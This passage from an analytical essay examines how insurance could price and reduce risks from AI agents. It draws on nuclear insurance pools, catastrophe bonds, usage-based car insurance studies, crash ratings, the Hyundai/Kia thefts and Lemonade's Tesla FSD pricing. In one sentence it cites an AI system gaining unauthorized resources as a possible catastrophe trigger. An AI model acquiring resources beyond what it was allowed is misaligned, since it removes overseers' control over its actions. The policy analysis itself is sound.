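Trout and colleagues list cloud computing and popular tools, along with shared models, as sources of this accumulation risk. Three companies supply about 60% of cloud capacity, and one flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce could have leaked customer data from every agent built on it. A court ruling can suddenly raise the cost of claims across the whole market. Groups of agents may also interact in unplanned ways, a subject that Trout and colleagues think no more than fifty people study full-time. However, most agent builders keep a backup model from a second developer, and rapid patching shortens the time a shared fault can do damage. Trout and colleagues say that universal attacks on AI agents have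 so far only been demonstrated by researchers, and that none has caused a major loss.

A loading for accumulation risk, the risk that one fault causes many claims at once, is a confusing signal for developers because it depends on a model's popularity as well as its safety. A safe model with 10,000 customers could get a higher loading than a less safe model with 50. An agent builder can reduce the loading by switching to a less common model, even if that model makes more mistakes.

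The model developer can reduce the potential loss from a shared fault by releasing new versions gradually. If the fault were discovered when only 5% of the 1,000 businesses had the new version, the loss would be $25 million instead of $500 million. An insurer could offer a discount for agents whose model developer does this. As with test results, though, the developer would benefit only if customers chose its model because of the discount.

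### How insurers priced nuclear power

Commercial nuclear power is the best precedent for insuring a dangerous new technology. Utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required them to carry it, and the government agreed to cover the largest losses. Insurers pooled their money in what is now American Nuclear Insurers.

The pool set its early prices with very little loss data, but they seem to have reflected the risk of an accident more realistically than the official estimates did. According to Trout, a 1981 study worked backwards from premiums and found that insurers were assuming one serious accident in about 400 reactor-years, while the leading government-commissioned report had estimated one in 20,000. A 1992 analysis of actual events supported the insurers' figure.

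This is impressive, but it may somewhat overstate the insurers' skill. Anyone inferring an accident rate from a premium has to separate the expected loss from loadings such as the charge for uncertainty. A cautious insurer with no idea of the true rate would also have set premiums that looked pessimistic. No operator could have learned how to improve from an average for all reactors, even an accurate one.

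American Nuclear Insurers, an insurance pool, says in *Engineering for Safety* that its engineers inspect sites to collect information for rating and recommend ways to make losses less likely and less severe. The pool can add a surcharge to a site's basic premium based on their findings. Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the government regulator's assessments and with a safety index kept by the industry's own monitoring body. The earlier-mentioned price differences of up to about 40% therefore seem to reflect real differences in safety, and operators also learn the reasons for their premiums.

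It is much harder to say how much the price differences made reactors safer, because the regulator and the industry body inspected the same plants and put their own pressure on operators. A reactor operator also controls the plant it insures, whereas an agent builder depends on a model that another company can change. The precedent supports pricing by engineering judgement, but it offers little support for charging by use because the inspection surcharge applies to a site.

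The pool's history also gives reason to doubt that low limits are temporary. American Nuclear Insurers raised its maximum cover in small steps, from $74 million in its early years to $140 million by the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Trout finds that, after inflation, it still offers little more than it did in 1957. Trout and colleagues hope that AI cover will reach billions of dollars per company by 2030.

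### Catastrophe bonds

Several proposals would raise money from outside ordinary insurance. Under the AI Frontiers plan, an AI developer sets up a separate company that sells bonds and keeps the proceeds in safe assets. The developer pays investors a yearly coupon. If a defined catastrophe occurs, some or all of the investors' money is lost to them and used to pay for the damage. The coupon has a base rate and a surcharge that depends on an independent index of the developer's safety, so safer developers pay less.

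The bonds would provide little cover at first. AI Frontiers suggests that five developers might each pay about $10 million a year. At a rate of 10% to 14%, that combined $50 million would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. Trout and colleagues discuss a catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage, of which the bonds would pay for at most 0.5%.

The definition of a catastrophe also affects the incentive. Paying only after a court awards damages is accurate but slow. Paying when a measurable event occurs, such as an AI system gaining unauthorized resources, is quick, but someone has to choose the right event in advance. Paying when industry-wide losses pass a threshold avoids arguments about blame but makes each developer's cost depend partly on its competitors' mistakes.

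AI developers know far more about the risk than investors do, so Trout and colleagues doubt that investors could price the bonds without the inspections and standards that insurers need anyway. Such bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market. AI shares would probably fall at the same time as investors lost money on the bonds. AI Frontiers argues that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, and that a failure to sell the bonds would suggest the risk is higher than developers admit. The bonds might equally fail to sell because investors didn't understand them.

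### A developers' mutual

Trout and colleagues are more hopeful about a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. The leading AI developers would insure one another against catastrophes, pay for shared safety research and inspect one another's work. They model it on Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures US nuclear operators. The rating agency AM Best notes that the insurer's engineers work closely with members to prevent losses, and that the insurer can demand ten times a member's yearly premium if it runs short of money, though it has never done so.

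US reactor operators also share the cost of large accidents under the Price-Anderson system. If a disaster exhausted the first layer of insurance, operators could owe up to $158 million for each of 95 reactors, or about $15 billion in total, according to the US nuclear regulator, the NRC. An operator would owe this however safe its own reactor was, which reduces its reward for being careful and gives it a strong reason to complain about careless operators elsewhere.

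An AI mutual would have far fewer members to share losses. If five developers each paid $10 million a year and could owe ten times that after a disaster, the extra payments would raise $500 million, about as much as the bonds. The members would also be close competitors, with good reasons to hide their work from one another's inspectors. A fault common to all their models could also cause losses for every member in the same month.

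### Mandatory cover

Trout proposes requiring a few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. They couldn't use a captive, an insurance company that a firm owns to insure itself. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few of them to sell cover of up to a few hundred million dollars at yearly prices of 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects the market to fail well above $500 million. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual and threaten to create a compulsory pool of insurers if they didn't. The pool would charge more than the mutual and probably spend less on prevention.

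If the law required insurance that nobody sold, AI development could halt. Trout acknowledges this risk and relies on the mutual or the pool to prevent it. He also grants that private oversight could crowd out public regulation, but argues that the two can reinforce each other, as when insurers pressed governments to require airbags. He does not claim that insurers could measure each developer's safety well from the start.

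### Charging for catastrophes by use

All three arrangements could add to the price of a task, but none naturally produces a per-use charge. If a developer's models complete 10 billion tasks a year, a $10 million bond coupon comes to 0.1 cents a task. If usage doubles, the coupon stays the same until the next bond sale, so the cost per task halves even though the risk has probably grown. A mutual could collect its regular premiums by the task, but not the payments it demanded after a disaster, because the tasks that caused the disaster would already be over. Under a mandate, the required cover could rise with use, as Trout suggests for smaller developers. That would discourage marginal uses without distinguishing safe developers from unsafe ones.

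For the developer, the size of the premium and the quality of the inspection matter more than the unit in which the premium is charged. A 40% difference on a $10 million premium is $4 million a year. That is small for companies that, according to AI Frontiers, spend hundreds of millions on safety research and compliance. On $2 billion of cover at 6%, the premium would be $120 million and the same 40% difference would be $48 million, or about half a cent for each of the 10 billion tasks.

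## Usage-based car insurance: how drivers respond

No insurer appears to charge for AI agents by the task, so there is little direct evidence of how AI companies would respond to such a charge. Car insurers have charged by use for years, and researchers have measured how drivers responded. Usage-based car insurance can mean pay-per-mile insurance, which lets drivers save money by driving less, or a monitored-driving discount, which depends on how they drive. The discount rewards care, such as braking more gently or keeping to the speed limit. The flat charge per AI task is more like per-mile pricing, because both affect the amount of activity.

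### Paying by the mile

Suppose every driver in a group causes 5 cents of expected losses per mile, and they drive an average of 12,000 miles a year. Ignoring the loading, an insurer that charges everyone the same amount must charge $600 a year. A driver who drives 6,000 miles pays $600 for $300 of expected losses, and one who drives 18,000 pays $600 for $900. If the insurer charged 5 cents a mile instead, each driver would pay for their own expected losses.

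The flat premium also makes extra miles too cheap. A 20-mile trip adds $1 of expected losses. A driver who values the trip at 60 cents more than its fuel and time will take it under a flat premium, but not if insurance costs 5 cents a mile.

The economist William Vickrey argued in 1968 that extra driving also puts other motorists at risk, and Aaron Edlin turned the argument into a model in 2003. A collision between two cars would not have happened if either driver had stayed at home. Suppose all accidents were of this kind and their number rose with the square of the total miles driven, *M*. Then, for some constant *k*:

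total losses = *k* × *M*²

average loss per mile = *k* × *M*

loss from one more mile = 2 × *k* × *M*

If every accident involved two cars and the average loss were 5 cents a mile, one more mile would add 10 cents in losses. A per-mile premium that covers only the insurer's own claims would charge for half of that. The gap is smaller in practice because many accidents involve a single car.

Edlin and Ian Parry used economic models to predict that drivers would cover about 10% fewer miles under per-mile insurance, according to *Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking* (Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu, 2017). The paper also cites a Brookings study in which 63.5% of households with insured vehicles would save money, by an average of $496 a year. Most of that saving would come from ending the subsidy for high-mileage drivers, which doesn't require anyone to drive differently.

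The price per mile still has to vary with risk. VTPI's *Pay-As-You-Drive Vehicle Insurance* points out that premiums become more accurate when insurers add mileage to the factors they already use, not when they charge every motorist the same fee per mile. Similarly, a per-task charge on AI needs rates that differ by task.

### Safer drivers or safer driving

Drivers in monitoring schemes may file fewer claims because safe drivers are more likely to sign up, or because people take more care when their insurer monitors them. Both effects help the insurer, but only the extra care prevents accidents.

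*Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) separated these effects using records of over a million drivers in 22 US states from 2012 to 2016. All were customers of one large insurer, which offered new customers a device that tracked mileage, night driving, speed and harsh braking for up to six months. Drivers who accepted got an immediate discount, which averaged 4.6% in the states where the researchers modelled demand. The insurer then used their driving scores to set a discount on later premiums, typically around 7%.

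In the first six months, drivers who completed the programme filed 0.014 fewer claims each than similar customers without the monitoring device, compared with an average of roughly 0.05. When monitoring ended, their claims rose by 0.009 each relative to those of the other customers. More careful driving therefore explains about 64% of the original gap, and the rest arose because safer drivers had chosen the programme.

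The volunteers' claims were 23% lower with the monitoring device than without it. They used it for an average of 142 days, and Jin and Vasserman estimate that six months of use would have cut claims by about 30%. The researchers had no claims data from before the drivers joined the insurer, but they found no similar change between later periods, which makes a coincidence unlikely. The estimate applies only to volunteers, who may find it easier than other people to change how they drive.

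Drivers probably stopped taking extra care because they were no longer rewarded for it. By the time the device came out, the insurer had set the discount, and gentle braking could no longer improve it. The score still predicted claims, though. Over the next six months, the best-scoring group's claims were 60% below those of drivers who had not enrolled, while the worst-scoring group's were 40% above. Nobody has published a comparable result for AI test scores.

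Reimers and Shiller (2018), in *Welfare Implications of Proprietary Data Collection*, dealt with selection differently. They counted vehicles in fatal accidents in each state, a total that doesn't change when a safe driver merely switches insurer. Five insurers introduced monitored discounts in different states at different times, and each additional insurer went with a 1.6% fall in the number of vehicles in fatal accidents. The average state had 2.88 such programmes by 2014, and about 9% of drivers were enrolled:

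1.6% × 2.88 ÷ 9% = 51%

This rough calculation implies that enrolled drivers halved their risk of a fatal accident, which is probably too large an effect. If 9% of drivers each had 30% fewer accidents, the total would fall by 2.7%, not 4.6%, and many enrolled drivers had already returned their devices. Jin and Vasserman also say that, for the programme they themselves studied, Reimers and Shiller used launch dates that were up to four years too early. The two studies agree that the effect was temporary. In Reimers and Shiller's data, most of the reduction came in the first three years after an insurer launched its programme.

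### Who kept the savings

The safest drivers got a smaller discount than their driving justified. Reimers and Shiller show that Progressive, the insurer that pioneered these programmes in most states, paid out 30.7% of its safest group's premiums in claims, compared with an industry average of 63.6%. Progressive could have cut these drivers' premiums by roughly another half before the group's payout ratio reached the average.

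Progressive could charge this much partly because no competitor had its drivers' scores. The first insurer to offer monitoring in a state raised its profits by about 14%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared once three or four competitors had entered. The published version, *The Impacts of Telematics on Competition and Consumer Behavior in Insurance* (2019), also finds that competition eroded the profits. An early AI insurer with private test data could similarly keep much of the savings from a developer's safety work, so the developer would get a smaller discount than its safety justified.

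In Jin and Vasserman's model, an insurer that had to publish its monitoring data would have less reason to pay drivers to enrol, so fewer would enrol and consumers would be worse off. The same could happen with AI telemetry if insurers had to give competitors the data they had paid developers to provide.

### Feedback or money

Jin and Vasserman could not tell whether drivers were responding to money or to being watched, because the programme they studied combined discounts with text messages and warning beeps. Soleymanian and colleagues, who had data on the driving itself, studied 135,540 new customers of a US insurer in 15 states, about 30% of whom enrolled in usage-based insurance. A device beeped at every hard brake, drivers could check a daily score, and safe driving earned a permanent discount of up to 25%, with an average of 12%.

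Over six months, enrolled drivers reduced hard braking by 21%, with most of the change in the first six weeks. They did not drive less. The researchers compared each driver with that driver's first week, so the result can't come from safer drivers joining the scheme. But they had no driving data from before enrolment or after the device was removed, and none for customers who didn't enrol. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The working paper's main regression shows a fall of 0.61 hard brakes a day. The paper gives starting levels ranging from about 4 to 5.5 a day, which would make the fall 11% to 15%.

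The financial incentive seems to have improved driving beyond the effect of the beeps. Four of the states had no-fault insurance, in which drivers claim from their own insurer regardless of who caused the accident. Premiums there averaged $131 a month, compared with $102 elsewhere, so the same percentage discount was worth more. Driving scores rose by 5.7 points in those states and 4.6 in the others. With only four no-fault states, some other difference between them and the rest could explain the gap. The published version, *Sensor Data and Behavioral Tracking* (2019), also links negative feedback to greater improvement.

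Two small randomized trials give stronger evidence that financial incentives change how people drive. *Pay-as-you-Drive Vehicle Insurance as a Tool to Reduce Crash Risk* (Bolderdijk and Steg, 2011) describes a Dutch trial with 141 drivers under 30. One group could earn up to €50 a month, including €30 for keeping to the speed limit. The control group received a fixed sum regardless of how they drove. The table shows the share of distance each group drove at least 6% above the limit.

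| Two-month phase | Paid for safe driving | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Before the payments | 18.6% | 17.9% |
| First payment phase | 17.7% | 19.0% |
| Second payment phase | 17.6% | 19.7% |
| After the payments | 20.5% | 19.7% |

If the paid drivers had followed the control group's trend, their speeding share would have reached 20.4% in the second payment phase. The payments therefore cut speeding by about 14%, but the effect vanished as soon as the payments stopped. The paid drivers could check how they were doing on a website, but most didn't visit it even in the first two months, so the money probably caused most of the reduction.

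The control group's share of speeding rose, and Bolderdijk and Steg suspect that drivers slowed down at first because they knew a device was recording them, then forgot about it. Better spring weather may explain part of the rise, but not the increase during the winter.

The Swedish trial was better designed to separate the effect of money from the effect of feedback. Hultkrantz and Lindberg (2009), in *Pay-as-you-speed*, recruited 95 drivers whose cars already had a device that flashed and sounded an alert when they were speeding. All received a monthly bonus and a report on their speeding. Some also lost up to about 11 or 22 US cents of the bonus for every minute above the limit.

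Severe speeding fell in every group in the first month. In the second month, it was down 64% among drivers who faced a charge but only 15% among those who didn't. The effect of feedback alone seems to have faded quickly. Doubling the charge made no detectable difference, but with about 16 drivers in each group, a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

Dutch researchers, however, later tested two kinds of feedback for pay-as-you-drive insurance and found both highly effective, according to Mindwise's *Drive safe and save money*. They concluded that drivers who look at the feedback may not need alerts in the car. More recent programmes coach drivers continuously with instant alerts, scores and badges. InsuranceNewsNet's *Understanding telematics* describes a 2025 case study in which this combination reduced risky driving and improved long-term habits, a more durable effect than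 the earlier trials found.

### Why mileage barely moved

The Dutch drivers could also earn €15 a month for driving less and €5 for avoiding weekend nights. Neither payment had a measurable effect. The sums were smaller than the reward for keeping to the speed limit, and drivers also told the researchers that both changes were very hard to make. Unlike slowing down, driving less means giving up a trip or finding another way to travel.

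This is some indirect evidence against the predicted 10% fall in mileage. A driver who pays for insurance entirely by the mile gains more from driving less than one who can earn a small bonus, and Bolderdijk and Steg mention an earlier pilot scheme that did reduce mileage. Deployers may also find it easier than drivers to cut activity, since they can change a setting to stop sending low-value tasks to the agent.

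### Drivers who refuse monitoring

Most drivers turn these schemes down, which limits the schemes' effect on accidents. Only 10% to 20% of new customers completed the programme that Jin and Vasserman studied. If 15% complete it and those customers file 30% fewer claims, total claims from new customers fall by at most 4.5%, and only for six months.

Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver would need $93 to compensate for being monitored. That amount covers any reason for disliking monitoring, including privacy, effort and inconvenience. In the programme that Soleymanian and colleagues studied, about 15% of enrolled drivers removed the device shortly after day 75, when they could first keep a permanent discount without it.

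Jin and Vasserman find that drivers disliked monitoring and could buy cheap policies elsewhere, so it didn't spread as it could in theory, with each group that enrols making refusal more expensive for the rest. Openness among AI developers could spread in the same way, but developers may be just as reluctant as drivers, so the hope that a few open developers would push the others to share their data looks optimistic.

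The Dutch trial was more encouraging, since privacy wasn't a big issue for most participants. Bolderdijk and Steg argue that people who expect to save money play down such worries. But the participants had volunteered, so the trial provides little evidence about people who would have refused.

Regulators also object to tracking. California prohibits the technology and other states limit it, largely to protect privacy, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Researcher from University of Chicago Provides Details of New Studies and Findings*, which covers the work of the legal scholar Omri Ben-Shahar. In *Exploring the Resistance to Data Technology* (2023), Ben-Shahar argues that such resistance has devastating social costs and concludes that the benefits of tracking far outweigh the loss of privacy. How far the benefits outweigh the loss depends on how many accidents tracking prevents, and the largest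 estimates of that number rest on weak evidence.

Insurers can also get driving scores without asking drivers to install a device. Hill (2024), a technology reporter, describes such scores, which drivers have trouble seeing. Drivers can't learn to brake more gently from a score they can't see, though an insurer can still use it to help tell safe drivers from dangerous ones.

### What AI companies share with drivers

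Discounts based on monitored driving changed how people drove when the driver paid the premium, controlled the risk, could see the measure and could respond the same day. AI companies only partly meet these conditions.

| | Deployer | Agent builder | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the premium | If it buys the cover | If it buys the cover | Only for its own cover |
| Controls the risk | Settings, access and choice of tasks | Tools, permissions and checks | The model's own behaviour |
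| Sees the measure | If the builder or insurer shares it | Usually, through logs and tests | Its own tests, but rarely customers' claims |
| Can respond the same day | By changing a setting or stopping a task | By restricting a tool, but not by redesigning the agent | By adjusting a filter, but not by training a new model |

A deployer is most like a driver when the danger comes from how it uses the agent. If a dashboard showed that refunds above $500 accounted for most of its premium, the deployer could start requiring approval for them the same day. When the danger comes from the model, the deployer can use the agent less or switch to another, but it can't fix the model. Lemonade's pricing of Tesla's driving software raises the same problem, because the car's owner pays for the insurance and Tesla writes the software.

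The agent builder comes closest to meeting all four conditions, provided it buys the insurance and its premium depends on its own record. But its improvements cost more than a driver's. The average enrolled driver paid $112 a month, so a 12% discount was worth about $13. That was enough to motivate drivers because braking gently takes almost no effort. On the $30,800 monthly premium in the earlier example, the same discount is worth about $3,700, which wouldn't pay for much of an engineer's time.

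Safety improvements can last longer in software than in driving. Careful driving takes effort on every trip, so drivers stop when the reward ends. A builder that fixes a bug to earn a discount will probably leave the fix in place after the discount ends, because removing it would take extra work. Safeguards that require ongoing effort or expense, such as human approval of large refunds, are more like careful driving and may be dropped when the discount ends.

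## Car makers and driving software: premiums paid by owners

A car's owner pays for the insurance, but the manufacturer decides how well the body protects people in a crash, how easily a thief can start the engine and how much a new bumper costs. A business that pays to insure an AI agent is in a similar position, because the model developer controls part of the risk. Insurers have set premiums by car model for decades, so there is some evidence on how manufacturers respond.

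### From claims to designs

US insurers pool their claims data by make and model through the Highway Loss Data Institute, which publishes the results. In theory, a model that costs more to insure is harder to sell. Suppose a sturdier bumper adds $100 to the price of a car and cuts the premium by $40 a year. A buyer who keeps the car for five years comes out $100 ahead. But the bumper helps the manufacturer sell cars only if buyers compare insurance quotes before they choose a model, and $40 a year is easy to overlook next to the price of a car.

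The difference is much larger for some cars. Teslas cost an average of $4,149 a year to insure, compared with $2,513 for all vehicles, according to *Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado* (Recamara, 2026). The main reason is the cost of repairs. Teslas have proprietary parts and aluminium bodies, and their sensors may need recalibrating after even a minor collision.

In January 2023, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that the company had lacked a good view of repair costs while other insurers paid them, and that since selling insurance itself it had changed its cars' design and software to make repairs cheaper. He gave no figures, and cheaper repairs aren't the same as fewer crashes. Still, this is a manufacturer's direct account of changing its product because of claims it had started to pay. Regulators can block this arrangement. New York rejected a filing from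 Tesla's insurance company because the company wanted to cover only Teslas, according to Beinsure's *Tesla Insurance blocked in New York over Tesla-only auto coverage* (2026).

### Crash ratings

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, crash-tests new car models and publishes ratings from good to poor. In 2012 it added a test in which the driver's-side quarter of a car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour. The impact misses most of the structure that manufacturers had built to absorb frontal crashes. Of the first 11 cars tested, all midsize models from upmarket brands, only three were rated good or acceptable.

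Manufacturers responded quickly. By mid-2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 models, according to IIHS, and nearly three-quarters of those models then earned a good rating.

Premiums probably explain little of this. Crashes of this kind produce only part of a model's claims, and insurers would have needed years of data to see a difference between two models. The ratings came out soon after the tests, covered one model at a time and exposed a specific weakness. Manufacturers could also advertise a good result.

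Passenger-side results are stronger evidence that the test itself drove the changes. In 2016, IIHS ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs, all of which had a good rating for the driver's side. Only one would have earned a good rating for the passenger side, and one would have rated poor. Some manufacturers had strengthened the side that IIHS tested and left the other weaker. A premium based on injury claims would have given them a reason to protect both sides, though less reason to protect the passenger's, since that seat is often empty. IIHS soon began rating the passenger side too.

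Holmström and Milgrom described this problem, in which rewarding the measured part of a job draws effort away from the rest. But the ratings do reflect how well cars protect drivers. Drivers of cars rated good in an older IIHS frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor.

Insurers deserve some credit for the safer designs, since they paid for the tests in the hope of fewer claims. But they got results mainly by publishing comparisons, rather than by charging owners different prices. Insurers could do the same for AI models by publishing tests of how often each model botches a refund or a database migration. Developers would see the results directly, even if deployers never noticed a difference in their premiums.

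### The Hyundai and Kia thefts

An immobilizer stops a car's engine from starting unless it detects a chip in the key. By the 2015 model year, immobilizers were standard on only 26% of Hyundai and Kia models in the United States, compared with 96% of other manufacturers' models. Thieves in Milwaukee found that they could start Hyundais and Kias without one by breaking open the steering column, and in 2022 videos of the method spread across the country. Theft claims per insured Hyundai or Kia rose more than tenfold between the first half of 2020 and the first half of 2023, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute.

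Before the videos, premiums gave the manufacturers very little reason to add an immobilizer. Among cars from the 2015 to 2019 model years, insurers received about 2.2 theft claims per 1,000 insured Hyundais and Kias in 2021, compared with 1.2 for other makes. If a theft costs $10,000, the extra claim per 1,000 cars adds $10 a year to the cost of insuring each one. If an immobilizer costs $50, even a buyer who knew about the difference would wait five years to recover the money.

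By 2023 the rate was about 11 claims per 1,000 cars, and the same calculation gives roughly $100 a year. That would have been a strong signal to a designer, but it came too late, because Hyundai had already made immobilizers standard on cars it built from November 2021. Owners of the older cars already on the road were paying the higher premiums.

In January 2023, State Farm and Progressive were refusing new cover for certain models in some cities rather than relying on price. In February, Hyundai and Kia announced free software for about 8.3 million vehicles. The software prevents the car from starting without a key in the ignition and lengthens the alarm from 30 seconds to a minute.

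The timing is only weak evidence that the insurers' refusals prompted the software, because software for millions of cars takes longer than a few weeks to develop and the companies were also under other pressure. Owners had been suing since 2021, city governments were suing or threatening to, and the federal road safety regulator was counting the deaths from crashes in stolen cars. The refusals probably did have some effect. Hyundai later arranged for insurers affiliated with the motoring organization AAA to offer cover to affected owners, which it probably would not have done if the refusals had not harmed it.

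The software worked fairly well. In 2024, the Highway Loss Data Institute found that theft claims were 53% lower for cars with the update than for similar cars without it. Owners who installed it may also have been more careful, so the software may not account for all of the difference. By the end of 2023, though, fewer than a third of eligible cars had the update. Vandalism claims rose for updated cars, probably because thieves broke in before discovering that their method no longer worked.

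Lawsuits and regulation produced more definite commitments than insurance did. Hyundai and Kia agreed in 2023 to a settlement with owners worth around $200 million. In December 2025 they settled with 35 state attorneys general, agreeing to fit immobilizers to all future US cars and to offer owners of older ones a free metal guard for the ignition. Canada had avoided most of the problem by requiring immobilizers on new cars from 2007, so Hyundai and Kia fitted them there but left them out of many of the same models in the United States. The companies knew how to fix the fault and what it would cost, but a $10 difference in an owner's premium did not give them a strong enough reason to do it.

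### Lemonade's price for Tesla's software

In January 2026 Lemonade, a digital insurer, began charging Tesla owners about half the usual rate per mile while Full Self-Driving (FSD) was engaged. FSD needs a person to watch the road constantly and take over when necessary. Like Roamly, Lemonade gets the mileage from the car's telemetry, which Tesla shares with the owner's permission. Lemonade's president, Shai Wininger, told investors that the company sets different prices for a parked car, a car driven by a person and a car driving itself. According to Claims Journal, Lemonade also uses the installed software version and the precision of the car's sensors to predict risk.

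Take an owner who drives 1,000 miles in a month at an illustrative 6 cents a mile. Without FSD, the miles cost $60. If FSD drives 600 of them, they cost:

400 × $0.06 + 600 × $0.03 = $42

Pay-per-mile customers also pay a monthly base rate, according to NerdWallet's *Lemonade Auto Insurance Review 2026* (2026). Suppose that rate is $60. FSD itself cost $99 a month when Lemonade launched the product.

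| | Owner drives every mile | FSD drives 600 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | $60 | $60 |
| Charge for miles | $60 | $42 |
| Insurance bill | $120 | $102 |
| FSD subscription | $0 | $99 |
| Total | $120 | $201 |

The saving of $18 is 15% of the insurance bill and less than a fifth of the subscription price. At 3 cents a mile, the owner would have to drive 3,300 miles a month with FSD before the discount paid for the software. Few people would subscribe for the discount alone. It matters more to owners who already have FSD, because they save 3 cents on every mile they drive with it. If FSD is safer on those miles, the discount could prevent accidents by encouraging owners to use it more, without any change to the software.

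Tesla's own insurance company offers a smaller discount of at most 10% off certain parts of the premium, and an owner gets the full discount once FSD drives half of the miles, according to Electrek's *Lemonade launches Tesla FSD insurance with 50% discount*. The two companies' percentages apply to different amounts, although Electrek calls Lemonade's discount five times bigger. On the $120 bill in the example, Tesla's discount would be worth up to $12 and Lemonade's would be worth $18.

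### The discount as evidence of safety

An insurer's prices should be more believable than a manufacturer's advertising, because an insurer loses money if it gives too large a discount. But there are several reasons to be cautious about treating Lemonade's price as an independent judgement that FSD halves the risk of driving.

The main evidence behind the discount came from Tesla. In slides for state legislators, Lemonade (2026) cites as its data Tesla's report of about 50% fewer crashes under FSD. A few weeks after the launch, Wininger also told investors that Lemonade's data showed FSD miles to be more than 50% safer, but the product's customers could have filed hardly any claims by then. Tesla gains from the discount, which makes its cars and software cheaper to own.

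An average also doesn't show where the software helps. Lemonade reports Tesla's figures as a 52% reduction in crashes overall, with a 63% reduction on other roads but only 14% on highways. An owner who uses FSD only on highways still gets the 50% discount. If highway miles without FSD also cost 6 cents each to insure, a 14% reduction in crashes would justify a price of about 5.2 cents per mile rather than 3.

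Easier roads can make software look safer than it is. Suppose people and the software both crash once per million miles on highways and four times per million on city streets. If 80% of the software's miles are on highways, it averages 1.6 crashes per million miles. If only 40% of the miles people drive themselves are on highways, they average 2.8. The software then appears 43% safer, even though it is equally safe on each type of road. Tesla's separate highway figures remove some of this problem, but differences in weather, traffic and when drivers choose to take over remain.

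Wininger said that the 50% describes how much a driver improves by using the technology, not how the technology performs alone. A safer version of FSD could therefore fail to reduce claims if drivers trusted it more and became less attentive. An AI agent with a human approver has the same problem, since its claims record reflects both the model and the approver.

Lemonade also wants to win customers. Wininger told investors that the lower rates make it cheaper to attract them, and that the company sets prices to earn the largest gross profit in dollars rather than to hit a particular loss ratio (claims paid as a share of premiums). Hemenway (2026), in *Insurtech Lemonade Posts $43.7M Loss for Q3*, reports that Lemonade's quarterly operating expenses rose from $141.2 million to nearly $192 million in a year as it invested in sales and marketing.

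If claims take up 65% of the ordinary price, a mile priced at 6 cents carries 3.9 cents of expected losses. At the discounted price of 3 cents, Lemonade would still collect enough to pay the claims if FSD cut losses by 23%. It would have little left for expenses, but a growing insurer might accept that for a while. The discount suggests that Lemonade expects FSD to reduce losses noticeably, but it doesn't show whether the company expects a reduction of a quarter or a half.

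Tesla's smaller discount, of no more than 10%, doesn't settle the question either. Part of any premium pays for theft and hail damage, which better driving doesn't prevent, and Tesla's insurer may see no need to give a bigger discount to owners who would buy its cover anyway. Electrek finds it telling that Tesla offers so small a discount while calling FSD nine to ten times safer than human drivers, which is a fair criticism of the advertising.

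### What happened after the launch

Lemonade promised in January that its prices would fall as the software became safer. Wininger told investors that prices would adjust automatically to software updates and better hardware. If they do, the prices would be among the fastest insurance signals, because Tesla could release an update and see owners' prices fall within days.

The public record has clearer evidence that Lemonade's FSD insurance spread to new states than that its price fell. Basenor's *Lemonade's 50% FSD Insurance Discount Reaches Tennessee* lists launches in Arizona in January, Oregon in February, Indiana and Colorado in June, and Tennessee in August. Lemonade (2026) announced the product in Missouri in September, and by November it was available in six states. The advertised discount was about 50% both in Arizona in January and in Tennessee in August, after seven months of software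 updates. Lemonade may have charged different rates for individual software versions without changing the advertised discount.

State regulation limits how automatic the pricing can be. Insurers have to file their rates with each state, and many states must approve them before use. In slides for legislators, Lemonade names filing and approval as the obstacle to the discount. A regulator could approve a formula that covers future software versions, but Lemonade would probably have to file again to change the formula itself. If AI insurers priced by model version, they could face the same delay wherever regulators control commercial rates.

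In October, Lemonade (2026) extended the product to older Teslas that run the software version FSD V14 Lite. Lemonade now has to set premiums for cars with different software and hardware. If it published a separate rate for each system, owners and Tesla could see how much safer the insurer thought the newer one was.

Lemonade hasn't shown that its own claims data support the discount. The highlights of its third-quarter results give the growth in car premiums and the number of FSD states, but no claims figures for FSD miles. Readers can't work out those figures from the company's overall results, which combine car, home, pet and renters' insurance.

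Even with full records, Lemonade would struggle to rate each version from its own customers' claims. If 10,000 customers each drove 600 miles a month under FSD, with one claim per 200,000 miles, there would be 30 claims a month, and the company would need three years to reach the usual actuarial standard of 1,082. Davis argues in *Your Tesla is a safer driver than you are says insurer* that losses from last quarter's version may have limited relevance to the next one. Tesla could compare versions much sooner because it has data from its whole fleet, so an insurer that wants to reward a new version quickly has to rely on the manufacturer whose software it is judging.

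### What a safer version is worth to Tesla

Suppose Tesla makes FSD safer and Lemonade raises the discount from 50% to 60%. The owner in the example saves another $3.60 a month. If Tesla could raise subscriptions by the whole amount, it would earn an extra $432,000 a year from 10,000 policyholders, or about $43 million from a million. Tesla could not capture all of this, because many owners wouldn't accept a higher subscription price in exchange for a lower insurance bill.

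Tesla has stronger reasons than owners' premiums to make its software safer. In August 2025, a Miami jury ordered the company to pay about $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system. Tesla contested the verdict. The company also hopes to run FSD without a supervising driver, and it can't do that widely until the software is much safer. Improvements made for these reasons will also lower owners' premiums, so a fall in premiums after an update would not show that insurance had caused the improvement.

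Lemonade's announcements describe prices that change in response to Tesla's updates, but give no example of an update Tesla made to get a lower price. Musk's account of cheaper repairs is better evidence that insurance changed Tesla's engineering, and in that case Tesla received the claims through its own insurance business.

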